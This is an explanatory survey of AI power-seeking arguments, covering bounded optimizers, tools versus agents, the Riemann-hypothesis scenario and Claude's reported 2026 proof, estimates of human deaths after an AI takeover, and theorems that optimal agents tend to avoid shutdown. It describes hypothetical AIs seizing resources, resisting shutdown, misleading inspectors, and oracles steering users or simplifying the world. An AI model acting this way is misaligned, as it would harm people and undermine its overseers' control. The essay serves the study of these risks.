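Whether a bounded optimizer seeks resources depends largely on whether the limit is part of its objective. A system scored on the best design that its own machine can find within an hour gains nothing from other machines. But if it is scored on the best design overall, and the hour is only when the operators will switch it off, the limit gives it a reason to seek more time or more machines, since either could lead to a better design. The limit would then protect people only to the extent that the system has difficulty finding a way around it, and that protection weakens as search methods improve.

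Narrowness is the bound people most often have in mind, and the easiest to apply to the wrong part of a system. Drexler recalled a conversation from around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, observed that a goal of narrow scope can be served by a subgoal of enormous scope. Minsky's example was a machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess and which converts everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Omohundro's later example of a chess robot that robs banks illustrates the same point. A narrow goal is therefore no protection if the system considers a wide range of ways to reach it.

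An ordinary chess program is harmless for another reason. It models only the 64 squares and the pieces on them, and its only actions are legal moves. No sequence of legal moves acquires resources outside the game, and the program could not evaluate one that did. These limits on what the system can represent and do remove the motive to seek resources, provided its incentives extend no further than its model, which some researchers dispute.

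Drexler did not want his argument to depend on systems knowing little. He expected broad knowledge to be valuable, and not threatening in itself, in tasks from driving cars to engineering a city's transport. A translation system, for example, gets better if it knows about sport, chemistry and human motives, but it still only turns one string of text into another. In the same year, Kumar and Garrabrant warned about transit design, fearing that a knowledgeable system would mislead its inspectors. Their warning conflicts with Drexler's view less than it seems to, because he was denying that knowledge gives a system a reason to seize resources, and a system with a small task could mislead its inspectors without having any use for more resources.

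### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His main example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. He wrote that it plans routes far better than he does but has no "utility" that it tries to maximize. It shows him a route, and he decides whether to follow it.

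In his definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, both a tool and an agent first use existing data to calculate which action would maximize some parameter. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarizes the calculation for its user, including the action, its probable effects along the way and other actions that would also score well. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering, which comes up with two plans. One is to kill all humans, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would show both to people, who would presumably reject the first.

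Karnofsky thought that all the software he knew of could work this way. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its candidate answers with a score for each. This counts strongly against the idea that intelligence by itself makes a system seek resources, since route planners have improved enormously without starting to seek them.

But the first step is the same for both kinds of system. If the cheapest way to supply a gigawatt is to flood an inhabited valley, a tool will recommend flooding it. The valley is spared only if a person reads the plan and rejects it, so its protection depends on how accurate the summary is and how carefully the person reads it. That is good enough for a route across town. But if the plan is for a power system with a hundred thousand parts and a thirty-year schedule, the reader may approve it without noticing that it floods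 the valley.

The essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that AI tools will stay tools. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents are worth more to their owners, because a system that waits for a person to approve each step is slow. It also argues that agents become more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data, experiments and calculations learns faster than one that takes what it is given. A firm that keeps its AI as a tool would then lose to a firm that lets its AI act. The "want" in the title refers to incentives, mostly those of the firms.

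Gwern also lists problems with systems that only answer questions. Such a system might steer its users towards easy questions, or find that it can answer more accurately if the world is simpler. For example, an oracle scored on how accurately it forecasts the region's demand for power would do very well if demand never changed, and demand would be steady if no people lived there.

The government in the running example has given in to the pressure Gwern describes. It asked its system to run the power supply as well as design it, since nobody wants to approve every movement of a sluice gate. Drexler expected competition to give people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, but moving a sluice gate is not a strategic decision, so he and Gwern could both be right about small matters like this. Letting a system act does not by itself lengthen its horizon or remove the limits on its task.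 Gwern's reply therefore weakens Drexler's case less than it weakens Karnofsky's. Drexler's case would be in more doubt if customers also paid for systems that pursue open-ended goals, such as the profits of a whole company, and some probably would.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Minsky also imagined his greedy machine working on mathematics. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take a version of this scenario from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. An AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, decides to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that can search through proofs more efficiently. In LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as much as possible, and exterminates humanity in the process. Bostrom used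 the same scenario in *Superintelligence*.

The thought experiment is a good one because its task looks so harmless. The task has a definite end, concerns only numbers, and doesn't involve anyone's welfare. It is also one of the few tasks from this field's thought experiments that has since been carried out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thought this was probably more Lean than people had ever written. The work did not lead to the outcome in the thought experiment, the destruction of the solar system.

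Anthropic has not said how much computation the proof took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) criticizes Alpöge for not addressing this, and argues that the company's enormous computing resources were central to the result. The closest public figures are from August, when a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the problem. The attempt failed, but Anthropic reported that it raised the proven minimum share of the function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. According to the blog of MindStudio, a software company, Claude ran 60 copies of itself as sub-agents, produced 31 million tokens (word fragments) of output and tried about 650 ideas that failed before it found one that worked. That is as much text as a couple of hundred novels, which is a lot for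 one request but negligible compared with the resources of a planet.

The human part in November is clearer. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of Alpöge's announcement. The announcement's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a result that the proof builds on, to 16 November. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered the search to the right analogue of that setting. Claude then supplied much of what was missing, including a startling suggestion about how long a chain of constructions should be. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström described the human contribution as "judicious and patient prompting".

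Mathematicians then had to decide how much checking was enough, which bears directly on infrastructure profusion. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and that one independently written checker verified the whole exported proof in under half an hour. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate set of checks, run on his university's servers. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities added checkers in several programming languages, including two that are formally proved never to accept a false proof. They ran these on an inert copy in case the original contained malicious code. A day after the announcement, they declared "full confidence" and stopped.

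Williams noted that the proof could in principle still be wrong if every checker had an unnoticed bug. Bostrom's agent would have kept writing checkers as long as each one made that slightly less likely. The mathematicians stopped because they had other uses for their time, which k represents in the calculation about backup plants.

People would have had to stop Minsky's machine, but MindStudio reports that in the August session the staff member mostly had to tell Claude to keep going. Claude was more than a tool in Karnofsky's sense, as Gwern had predicted of tools, because it ran about 2,400 commands on a computer and directed its own sub-agents. The task still stayed bounded. This is good evidence for Drexler's claim that people can apply a very capable system to a very hard problem without giving it an open-ended goal. The session also undermines Minsky's premise that a proof would require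 a planetary-scale search, since the successful approach used ideas from other parts of number theory and one company's computers were enough.

The proof is much weaker evidence about maximizers. Nobody had given Claude the single final goal of maximizing the probability that the hypothesis is proved, and Claude could not have dismantled the Earth even with that goal. Bostrom's prediction was about far more powerful systems, so he and Drexler would both have expected the planet to survive November 2026, and its survival cannot favour either of them. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to bounded tasks, because a checker can confirm a finished proof in half an hour. No comparably quick check can confirm that a region will have power for thirty years, so an agent with that goal would have much more uncertainty left to reduce.

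The result did not reassure Yudkowsky. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the hypothesis the mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including building better AI. Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that such systems might still struggle to plan a wedding. Acquiring resources involves suppliers, officials and other people's plans, as a wedding does, but checking a bank balance or an electricity meter is about as easy as checking a proof.

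## The case that sparing people is cheap enough to happen

Suppose an AI has a use for unlimited resources and nobody can stop it from taking them. It might still leave people alive if it gives them even a little weight, because the Earth is a tiny part of what it could have. In their Theorem 3, Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare that weight with what the AI would gain by not sparing people, and several researchers think this gain is so small that almost any weight would exceed it.

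### Christiano's numbers

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, restated the argument that an indifferent AI would burn the biosphere for fuel no matter how much energy it could get elsewhere. Christiano objected in the comments that Soares should say how much the AI would gain. He guessed that killing people would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

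An AI that didn't spare people would mostly gain time. Industrializing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down by about a month. That delay would permanently reduce the resources it could reach, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of range. If that process takes roughly ten billion years, a month is one part in 120 billion of it, which is within Christiano's range. The fuel in the biosphere matters far less. Soares recalled that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Even if the whole planet were that rich in fuel, the Sun puts out as much energy in less than half a millisecond.

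Christiano argued that with so little at stake, "even tiny preferences one way or the other" would decide what happens to people. A trillionth of humanity's income is about 100 dollars a year. He thought most societies would spend much more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He suspected that most minds have similarly messy preferences, and he knew of no plausible model of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all about the civilization that built it.

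Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent, but he thought an indifferent AI killing people for resources was an unlikely cause. He considered conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely one. An AI that moves a few days faster can win a much larger share at its rivals' expense, even though the extra speed brings AIs as a whole almost nothing in the long run. He also worried about weak AIs, which might carry out threats during a takeover or find no way to make people harmless except by killing them. Other AIs might be impatient, dislike people, or want something besides resources, such as turning the Earth in particular into a data centre. He ranked all of these above an AI that "literally doesn't care at all" and kills for the resources.

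Soares replied that he hadn't thought much about the question. He expected one AI to win quickly, without a long fight over resources. He found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expected such an AI to build an optimized imitation of humanity, which he counted as killing us. He then added a sentence to the top of his post limiting it to AIs that are truly indifferent. With that limit, he and Christiano disagree more about how likely an AI is to be indifferent than about what an indifferent AI would do.

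Carl Shulman, who sided with Christiano, also disputed Soares's claim that an AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival. He wrote that an AI civilization could assign several superintelligent police to every person, and that running them would take little energy compared with that in the person's food. He thought getting this right mattered because most people care more about whether their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies.

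Yudkowsky and Soares later took up the question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the supplement to their book, and their answer was "Not in the way that matters." They deny that niceness is a single scale. An AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time need not be 95 percent nice, and it might have slightly human-like preferences that leave actual humans with nothing. This is a better objection than Soares's first one, because they accept that some concern is likely and dispute only that it would be for the people who exist.

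### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research uses these considerations to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people then alive would die, averaged over outcomes where everyone dies and outcomes where few do. He puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. He describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He also counts some fates as death that others might not, such as an AI rewiring somebody's brain until they are a different person.

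Greenblatt begins with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent it. He gives an 85 percent chance that they have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that slight motivation isn't enough. So the chance that it exists and suffices is

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He raises this a little, partly because he sees a 30 percent chance of much stronger concern and partly because the AIs may not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25 percent chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

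To those 15 points he adds about 4 for AIs that actively want people dead and 5 for the takeover itself, which brings the chance of extinction to roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases he guesses that 35 percent of people die, so the expected share of deaths is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The result depends heavily on the 85 percent estimate. One reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. With 0.15 in place of 0.85, the first product falls from 0.68 to 0.12. The reader argued that a takeover is evidence about what the AIs want, since developers who had made an AI faithfully care about people would probably have avoided the takeover too.

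Greenblatt's 85 percent also includes cases in which others give the AI a reason to keep people alive. Aliens whom the AI meets later might compensate it for having done so. Agents it never meets might also compensate it through what decision theorists call acausal trade, in which each side helps the other because it predicts that the other will do the same. The sceptical reader thought compensation from aliens was the most likely of these routes, at 5 to 10 percent. Without such compensation, the case depends on what training happens to instil in an AI, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

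### When slight concern is not enough

A month's delay is a small loss only for a patient AI, which would lose a billionth of everything it values. An AI that discounted the future at 1 percent a year would lose about 0.08 percent, more than 800,000 times as much. Greenblatt points out that impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI would care less about rewards that arrive late and would be more willing to make deals with people.

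An AI loses even more by sparing people if it has competitors. Suppose two equal AIs each double their factories every month, and one waits a month for the sake of the people in its way. Its rival then has twice as many factories, so the waiting AI's share falls from a half to a third. The two could agree to wait together, and Greenblatt treats a race as fatal only if the AIs cannot coordinate.

An AI might also care slightly about people but never act on it. People and organizations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities that require few resources but are unrelated to the rest of their work. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely for an AI already managing a huge industrial expansion.

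The word "slight" raises a further difficulty, because a tiny share of an AI's resources can be an enormous amount. The sceptical reader described an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. The reader thought that such an AI would slow its expansion to spare people. But if it can reach 10²⁰ stars, a trillionth of them is 100 million, so it would kill everyone rather than give up even the smallest share in Christiano's range. An AI that puts a fixed value on each life may therefore care a good deal by ordinary standards and still kill everyone. Christiano's argument depends on an AI that would give up a small fraction of whatever it turns out to have, as people do when they give a percentage of their income to charity.

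AIs that care enough about people to spare them may not do much more for them. Greenblatt guesses that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources, and that keeping people only as uploads, software copies of their brains, might take a trillionth. AIs unwilling to preserve the whole planet could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

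Some advocates of rapid AI development hold that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) responded by imagining an AI that encloses the Sun in a Dyson shell, a layer of solar collectors that catches all its light. To keep the Earth lit, the AI would have to leave a hole in the shell, which he calculated would mean giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of the 170 billion dollars owned by Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, is about 77 dollars. Yudkowsky argued that the AI would not give up the sunlight just because the fraction is small, as Arnault would not give someone 77 dollars just because he can afford it.

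Yudkowsky got the figure from a language model, and it is correct as the Earth's share of sunlight. The Earth blocks light like a disc of radius R, about 6,370 kilometres. At the Earth's distance d, about 149.6 million kilometres, the Sun's light has spread evenly over a sphere, so the Earth's share is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Commenters objected more to the analogy than to the arithmetic. They pointed out that Arnault has given something like 100 million dollars to charity, over a million times the share of his wealth in question. Yudkowsky's narrower point was that Arnault could make about two billion 77-dollar purchases before his money ran out, and his wealth gives him no reason to spend any of it on you. One commenter added that a late AI model might feel it owed its immediate predecessors at least as much as it owed people, and each of them could ask for an Earth of its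 own. Another replied that people would only be asking to keep something they already have.

None of this contradicts Christiano, who never claimed that an AI would want to spare people just because doing so takes few resources. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so powering everyone would take 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

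One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI might spare people even if it didn't care about them at all. The United States could easily conquer Costa Rica, but the invasion, though cheap, would cost more than it gained. An AI might likewise find that people's atoms were not worth a fight. This is a reasonable point about deliberate killing for materials, but it doesn't apply to industrial expansion, where the AI kills people by ignoring them and has to go to extra trouble to spare them.

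### What the hole would take

Yudkowsky's fraction would also be the size of the hole if the Sun were a point. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the hole would then be about 2,500 kilometres in radius. But the Sun is over a hundred times as wide as the Earth, and light reaches the Earth from every part of its face. A collector blocks some of the Earth's light if it lies on any straight line from the Sun's face to the Earth. Together these lines fill a tapering beam, whose radius at distance r from the Sun is

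ρ = S(1 − r/d) + R(r/d)

where S is the Sun's radius, 696,000 kilometres. Mercury's average distance is 57.9 million kilometres, which gives a ρ of about 429,000 kilometres. The hole then covers (ρ/2r)² of the sphere, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is some 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure.

The Earth also moves, so the hole has to follow it around the Sun. Each collector could turn edge-on as it crosses the beam. If the AI kept the whole track clear all year instead, the empty band would cover ρ/r of the sphere, or about 0.74 percent. Collectors in ordinary orbits couldn't leave such a band empty, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. The AI would have to hold the collectors in place, for example by making them so light that sunlight pushes them outward as hard as gravity pulls them in.

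Nearly all the light that passes through the moving hole misses the Earth, so a second set of collectors further out could catch it and bring the loss back towards Yudkowsky's figure. To compare these losses with Christiano's month, suppose an AI must gather ten years of the Sun's full output before it can send probes to other stars.

| Design | Share of sunlight given up | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
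| Only the light that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 seconds |
| Moving hole at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 hours |
| Permanently empty band | 0.74 percent | 27 days |

Even the most wasteful design stays within about a month, not counting whatever it takes to keep the collectors' waste heat away from the Earth. The choice of design hardly matters to an AI that hopes to settle distant galaxies, but it matters a great deal to one that cares only about the energy it gets from this one star. If that AI were willing to give up a billionth of that energy to spare people, it would accept the first design but neither of the others.

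### Concern without a concept of people

Christiano and Greenblatt both have in mind AIs that know about people. It seems to follow from their argument, though neither of them draws the inference, that slight concern for people cannot protect them from an AI that has no concept of them. Take the power system from earlier, which scored a plan with cost c and human fate h at −c, and give it a slight concern:

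U(c, h) = −c + εV(h)

Here V measures how well people fare and ε is a small positive number. To choose between the valley and the desert, the system has to predict h for each. If its world model contains no people, it cannot predict any difference in h between the two plans, so the second term is the same for both and cancels. The system builds in the valley to save its 10 million dollars, as it would if ε were zero or a thousand times larger. Outsiders couldn't pay the AI to keep people alive either, because it wouldn't know what it was agreeing to keep, although it could accept payment for leaving a planet untouched.

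A broader concern that doesn't depend on any special interest in humans might do better. A comment under Soares's post suggests that training on human culture could leave an AI with a respect for the boundaries of whatever beings already exist. Such an AI would not want to create people, but it would leave them alone, as it would a species of octopus people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a similar comparison with humans, who probably wouldn't let an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took trivial resources. But the AI would still have to recognize a civilization when it found one, which the ignorant power system could not do.

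An AI that cared about existing structures in general could spare people without recognising them as people. If it slightly preferred to leave intricate arrangements of matter as it found them, it would have a reason to build in an empty desert rather than an inhabited valley, whoever lived there. But sparing the Earth would give up little only because the Earth is a small part of what the AI could use. An AI that protected every existing structure equally would also have to spare Mercury's craters and every asteroid, and soon everything else it wanted to use. Its concern would have to favour structures that are rare or unusually complex. Living things might well qualify, but somebody would have to choose how to measure rarity or complexity, or training would have to produce a suitable measure by luck.

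In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, also from the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares raise another doubt about drives to preserve things. People who value nature might still alter screwworm flies to stop them from tunneling through living flesh. An AI that valued humanity in the same way might edit out our loneliness, or our music. A system that doesn't represent people doesn't pose this particular danger, because it cannot object to their loneliness.

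A system that doesn't know what a person is also can't use the ways of keeping people alive that take fewer resources, such as building them a shelter. It would have to preserve their surroundings, and preserving buildings would not be enough. If it diverted a town's river, the residents would lose their drinking water even if every building stayed standing. To protect them, the system would also have to preserve the river's flow, the harvest and the range of temperatures through the year. It could represent all of these without knowing that anyone drinks, eats or feels the cold.

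## What the power-seeking theorems prove without mentioning people

Bostrom's convergence thesis is about most final goals, but its defenders usually argue from one goal at a time, such as making paperclips or winning at chess. Testing it requires an exact definition of a goal and a way of counting goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides both for a standard mathematical model of an agent. It proves that in many environments, the agent does best under most goals by keeping its options open, which usually means staying switched on.

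### States, rewards and power

The model is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, and in each state the agent picks one of a finite set of actions. The action determines the next state, or the probabilities of several next states. The agent always knows which state it is in. Each state s has a reward R(s), a number that the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A goal in this model is a list of rewards, one for each state.

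The agent discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 8 that is three steps away is worth 1 to an agent with γ = 0.5 and about 7.8 to an agent with γ = 0.99. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total that the agent can expect to collect starting from state s.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average the optimal value over many reward functions. They first subtract R(s), because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. They also multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, because otherwise the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The power of state s is then

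POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E stands for the average over the reward functions. This is roughly the reward per step that the agent could expect from its next step onwards if it had yet to find out what its goal was.

Suppose the government's power system has two actions at the start. One leads to a state called "off", which the system never leaves. The other leads to a junction, from which the system must build either a dam or a reactor and stay with that choice for good. Let each state's reward be a random draw between 0 and 1. The average reward in the off state is 1/2, and so is the state's power. From the junction, the system can take the better of two draws, which averages 2/3, so the junction's power is 2/3. Both figures hold for every value of γ.

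### Counting the orderings

Drawing rewards differently can reverse this comparison. If only the off state ever carries a reward, it has the most power a state can have. Turner and colleagues therefore defined "most reward functions" without assuming which goals are likely. They take any reward function and list its permutations, which are the ways of assigning the same numbers to the states. In their sense, most reward functions favour an action over an alternative if, for every starting reward function, at least as many permutations favour the action as favour the alternative.

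Suppose now that the power system is so patient that it cares only about its average reward over an endless future. It passes through the junction once, so the reward there makes no difference, and it heads for the end state with the highest reward. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can fall on the three end states in six ways:

| Off | Dam | Reactor | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
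| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Go to the junction |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Go to the junction |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Go to the junction |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Go to the junction |

Four of the six orderings, or two thirds, favour keeping options open. Any three distinct numbers would give the same result. With 99 end states beyond the junction instead of two, 99 percent of the orderings would favour going there.

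The general proof pairs reward functions instead of listing them. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of the off state and the dam makes going to the junction best. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many favour the junction as favour shutdown. The argument works whenever the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, meaning that relabelling the states can make the smaller set part of the larger one.

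The result depends on how much the agent values future rewards. An agent with γ close to 0 compares only the reward of the off state with the reward of the junction, and half of the orderings favor each. This agrees with the earlier observation that a system with a short horizon has less reason to gather resources, although the theorem is about options and the observation was about machines and coal.

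Turner and colleagues also show that for an agent maximizing average reward, most reward functions make it best not to settle permanently in any one given state if it can reach at least two others where it could stay. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, running into the nearest ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings within reach. The theorem also applies to a spot in the middle of a room. Most reward functions give a robot no reason to stay there for ever, though it may still cross the spot on its way elsewhere.

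The definition of an optimal agent does not imply that it seeks power. In one of the paper's examples, a state with access to three end states has a power of 3/4, and a state with access to only two of them has a power of 2/3. Moving to the less powerful state is still the best first step with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. For example, a system that already knows it will build a dam does better to start on the dam than to acquire general-purpose machinery.

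### No people in the diagram

The proof does not depend on what the states represent. If the three end states were squares on a board, the count would still be four in six. The theorem therefore applies equally to an optimizer with no model of people and to one with a detailed model of them. Even if an engineer pulls the switch, the system only has to represent which of its actions lead to the off state.

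The theorem is general, but it counts only the options that the model contains. If the model's states describe dams and reactors but not the people downstream, two futures that differ only in whether those people drown are the same state, and counting states cannot show which one will happen. The same is true of any land that the model leaves out.

The theorem's claim about most permutations of an objective also isn't specific to indifferent agents, because permuting an indifferent objective can produce one that depends on whether people live. Suppose a model has four states, in which a plant is either built or not and the residents are either alive or dead. An indifferent objective might give 1 to both states with a plant and 0 to the other two. Two 1s and two 0s can be assigned to the four states in six ways. Only two of these ignore the residents, rewarding either the plant or its absence.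 Two others depend only on whether the residents live, one rewarding their survival and the other their deaths. The last two reward particular combinations of the plant's state and the residents'.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They add that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power in their sense takes power from others. Their proofs cover only optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments, and they note that most real tasks are not fully observable and that trained agents are rarely optimal.

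In one respect, the theorem counts against environmental destruction. Turner and colleagues mention a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would remove options and add none, so under most reward functions it is best to leave the vase alone for now. Flooding a valley is about as hard to reverse, and a system that had not yet decided what to do with the valley would have the same reason to wait. However, this protects the valley only until the system decides to build a reservoir there.

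### Agents that make mistakes

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. Its results cover procedures that take a parameter, such as a reward function, and produce a choice. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the parameter turns every choice from the first set into a choice from the second. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then at least n times as many parameter settings lead to the second set as to the first. In the power system example, n is 2, because either the dam or the reactor can swap rewards with the off state.

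The theorem covers a very wide range of procedures. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to his death only if the number is 1. Five of the six settings keep him alive, although the procedure does no planning. Another example ignores its parameter and picks an ending at random. Turner and Tadepalli say that such procedures tend to seek power because, for most settings, they are more likely to produce an outcome from the larger set. The theorem applies this broadly because it requires very little of the agent, and for the same reason it cannot establish that the agent has a motive.

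The theorem's prediction depends heavily on what the parameter attaches to. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in a temple full of traps. If only one of five possible first moves keeps the player alive, and an agent attaches rewards to the moves themselves, four fifths of the orderings make a fatal move best. If the agent instead attaches rewards to what is on the screen a thousand steps later, most orderings make survival best, because a living player can reach far more screens. So the theorem predicts survival for agents that care about later outcomes, but it can predict the opposite for agents that care only about their next move.

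Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never left the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards could have sent it anywhere else. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can fetch a sword from one of them. If a key in the first room carries a higher reward than the sword, swapping the two rewards is enough to make the algorithm fetch the sword instead. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that agents trained by sufficiently powerful methods will seek power in the real world under most reward settings. This depends on their assumption, which they do not show to be true, that different rewards in training produce correspondingly different goals inside the agent.

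### Goals that fit the training

Developers do not choose an agent's goals by shuffling reward values. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for this by considering only goals that fit what an agent did in training. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best available. Their example is CoinRun, a game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit as goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

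Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent reaches a state it never met in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training either, so training doesn't constrain their rewards, and swapping those rewards around gives another goal compatible with training. If the agent can keep returning to n of the reachable states and is patient enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

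How patient it has to be depends on how far away those states are. In this version of the model, shutdown pays its reward only once, while a state that the agent revisits pays every time. The agent's discounted number of visits must come to more than 1. If it needs ten steps to reach a state and then stays there, that number is

γ⁹ / (1 − γ)

which is about 3.9 when γ is 0.9 and about 0.004 when γ is 0.5. The state counts towards n in the first case but not in the second.

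Some of the other assumptions are hard to accept. The agent must never be able to return to anything it saw in training. For the power system, that would mean never again encountering any kind of river or turbine it saw in training. Rewards also must not be negative. This excludes a system that minimizes cost, because every step gives it a negative reward and it does best by stopping, unless it has to keep supplying power.

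The most important assumption is that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set. The CoinRun agent gives reason to doubt this, because on the altered levels it extended a simple pattern from its training, going to the end, rather than behaving as if it had an arbitrary goal. If training usually produces goals that extend simple patterns, a trained agent's behaviour in a new situation depends on the pattern, and the true probability could be far from n/(n + 1). Krakovna and Kramar describe all of these as simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely they are to hold.

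### Power without states

Tarsney wanted a result that did not depend on discounted rewards. In his decision trees, an agent faces choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. At each point, it can choose among strategies, each of which produces a lottery, or probability distribution over outcomes. The agent has more power if the set of lotteries it can produce is larger. Tarsney considers a "random agent", which maximizes expected utility for a utility function drawn at random. He requires only that the draw favours no outcome over another, excludes no utility function in advance, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent among all outcomes.

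If one option gives access to every lottery that another offers, plus some others, a random agent is more likely to take the first option, but not certain to, because the extra lotteries may be of no use to it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can get a little more of whatever it wants, a random agent takes the more powerful option with probability 1. It would even accept a small risk of something bad to get that option. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can have this effect, but admits that supposing they help with every possible end takes quite a bit of idealization.

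Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. In an example constructed as in Tarsney's proof, an agent has two options and ten possible outcomes. The first option lets it rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, because the second leaves a 1/12 chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because it raises the chance of getting that outcome from 1/9 to 1/4. Which option a random agent is more likely to take therefore depends on whether it is easy or hard to please. Tarsney proves that this prevents any ranking that covers every pair of options from predicting the choices of random agents in general.

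Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, does not have this problem. No agent with preferences could be in a better position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. An AI with a good chance of getting it would be tempted unless it already expected to do very well without it, or the attempt required a large sacrifice. If AIs instead live in a world with many other agents, where even the strongest cannot hope to control everything, Tarsney thinks convergence may be little help in predicting what they will do.

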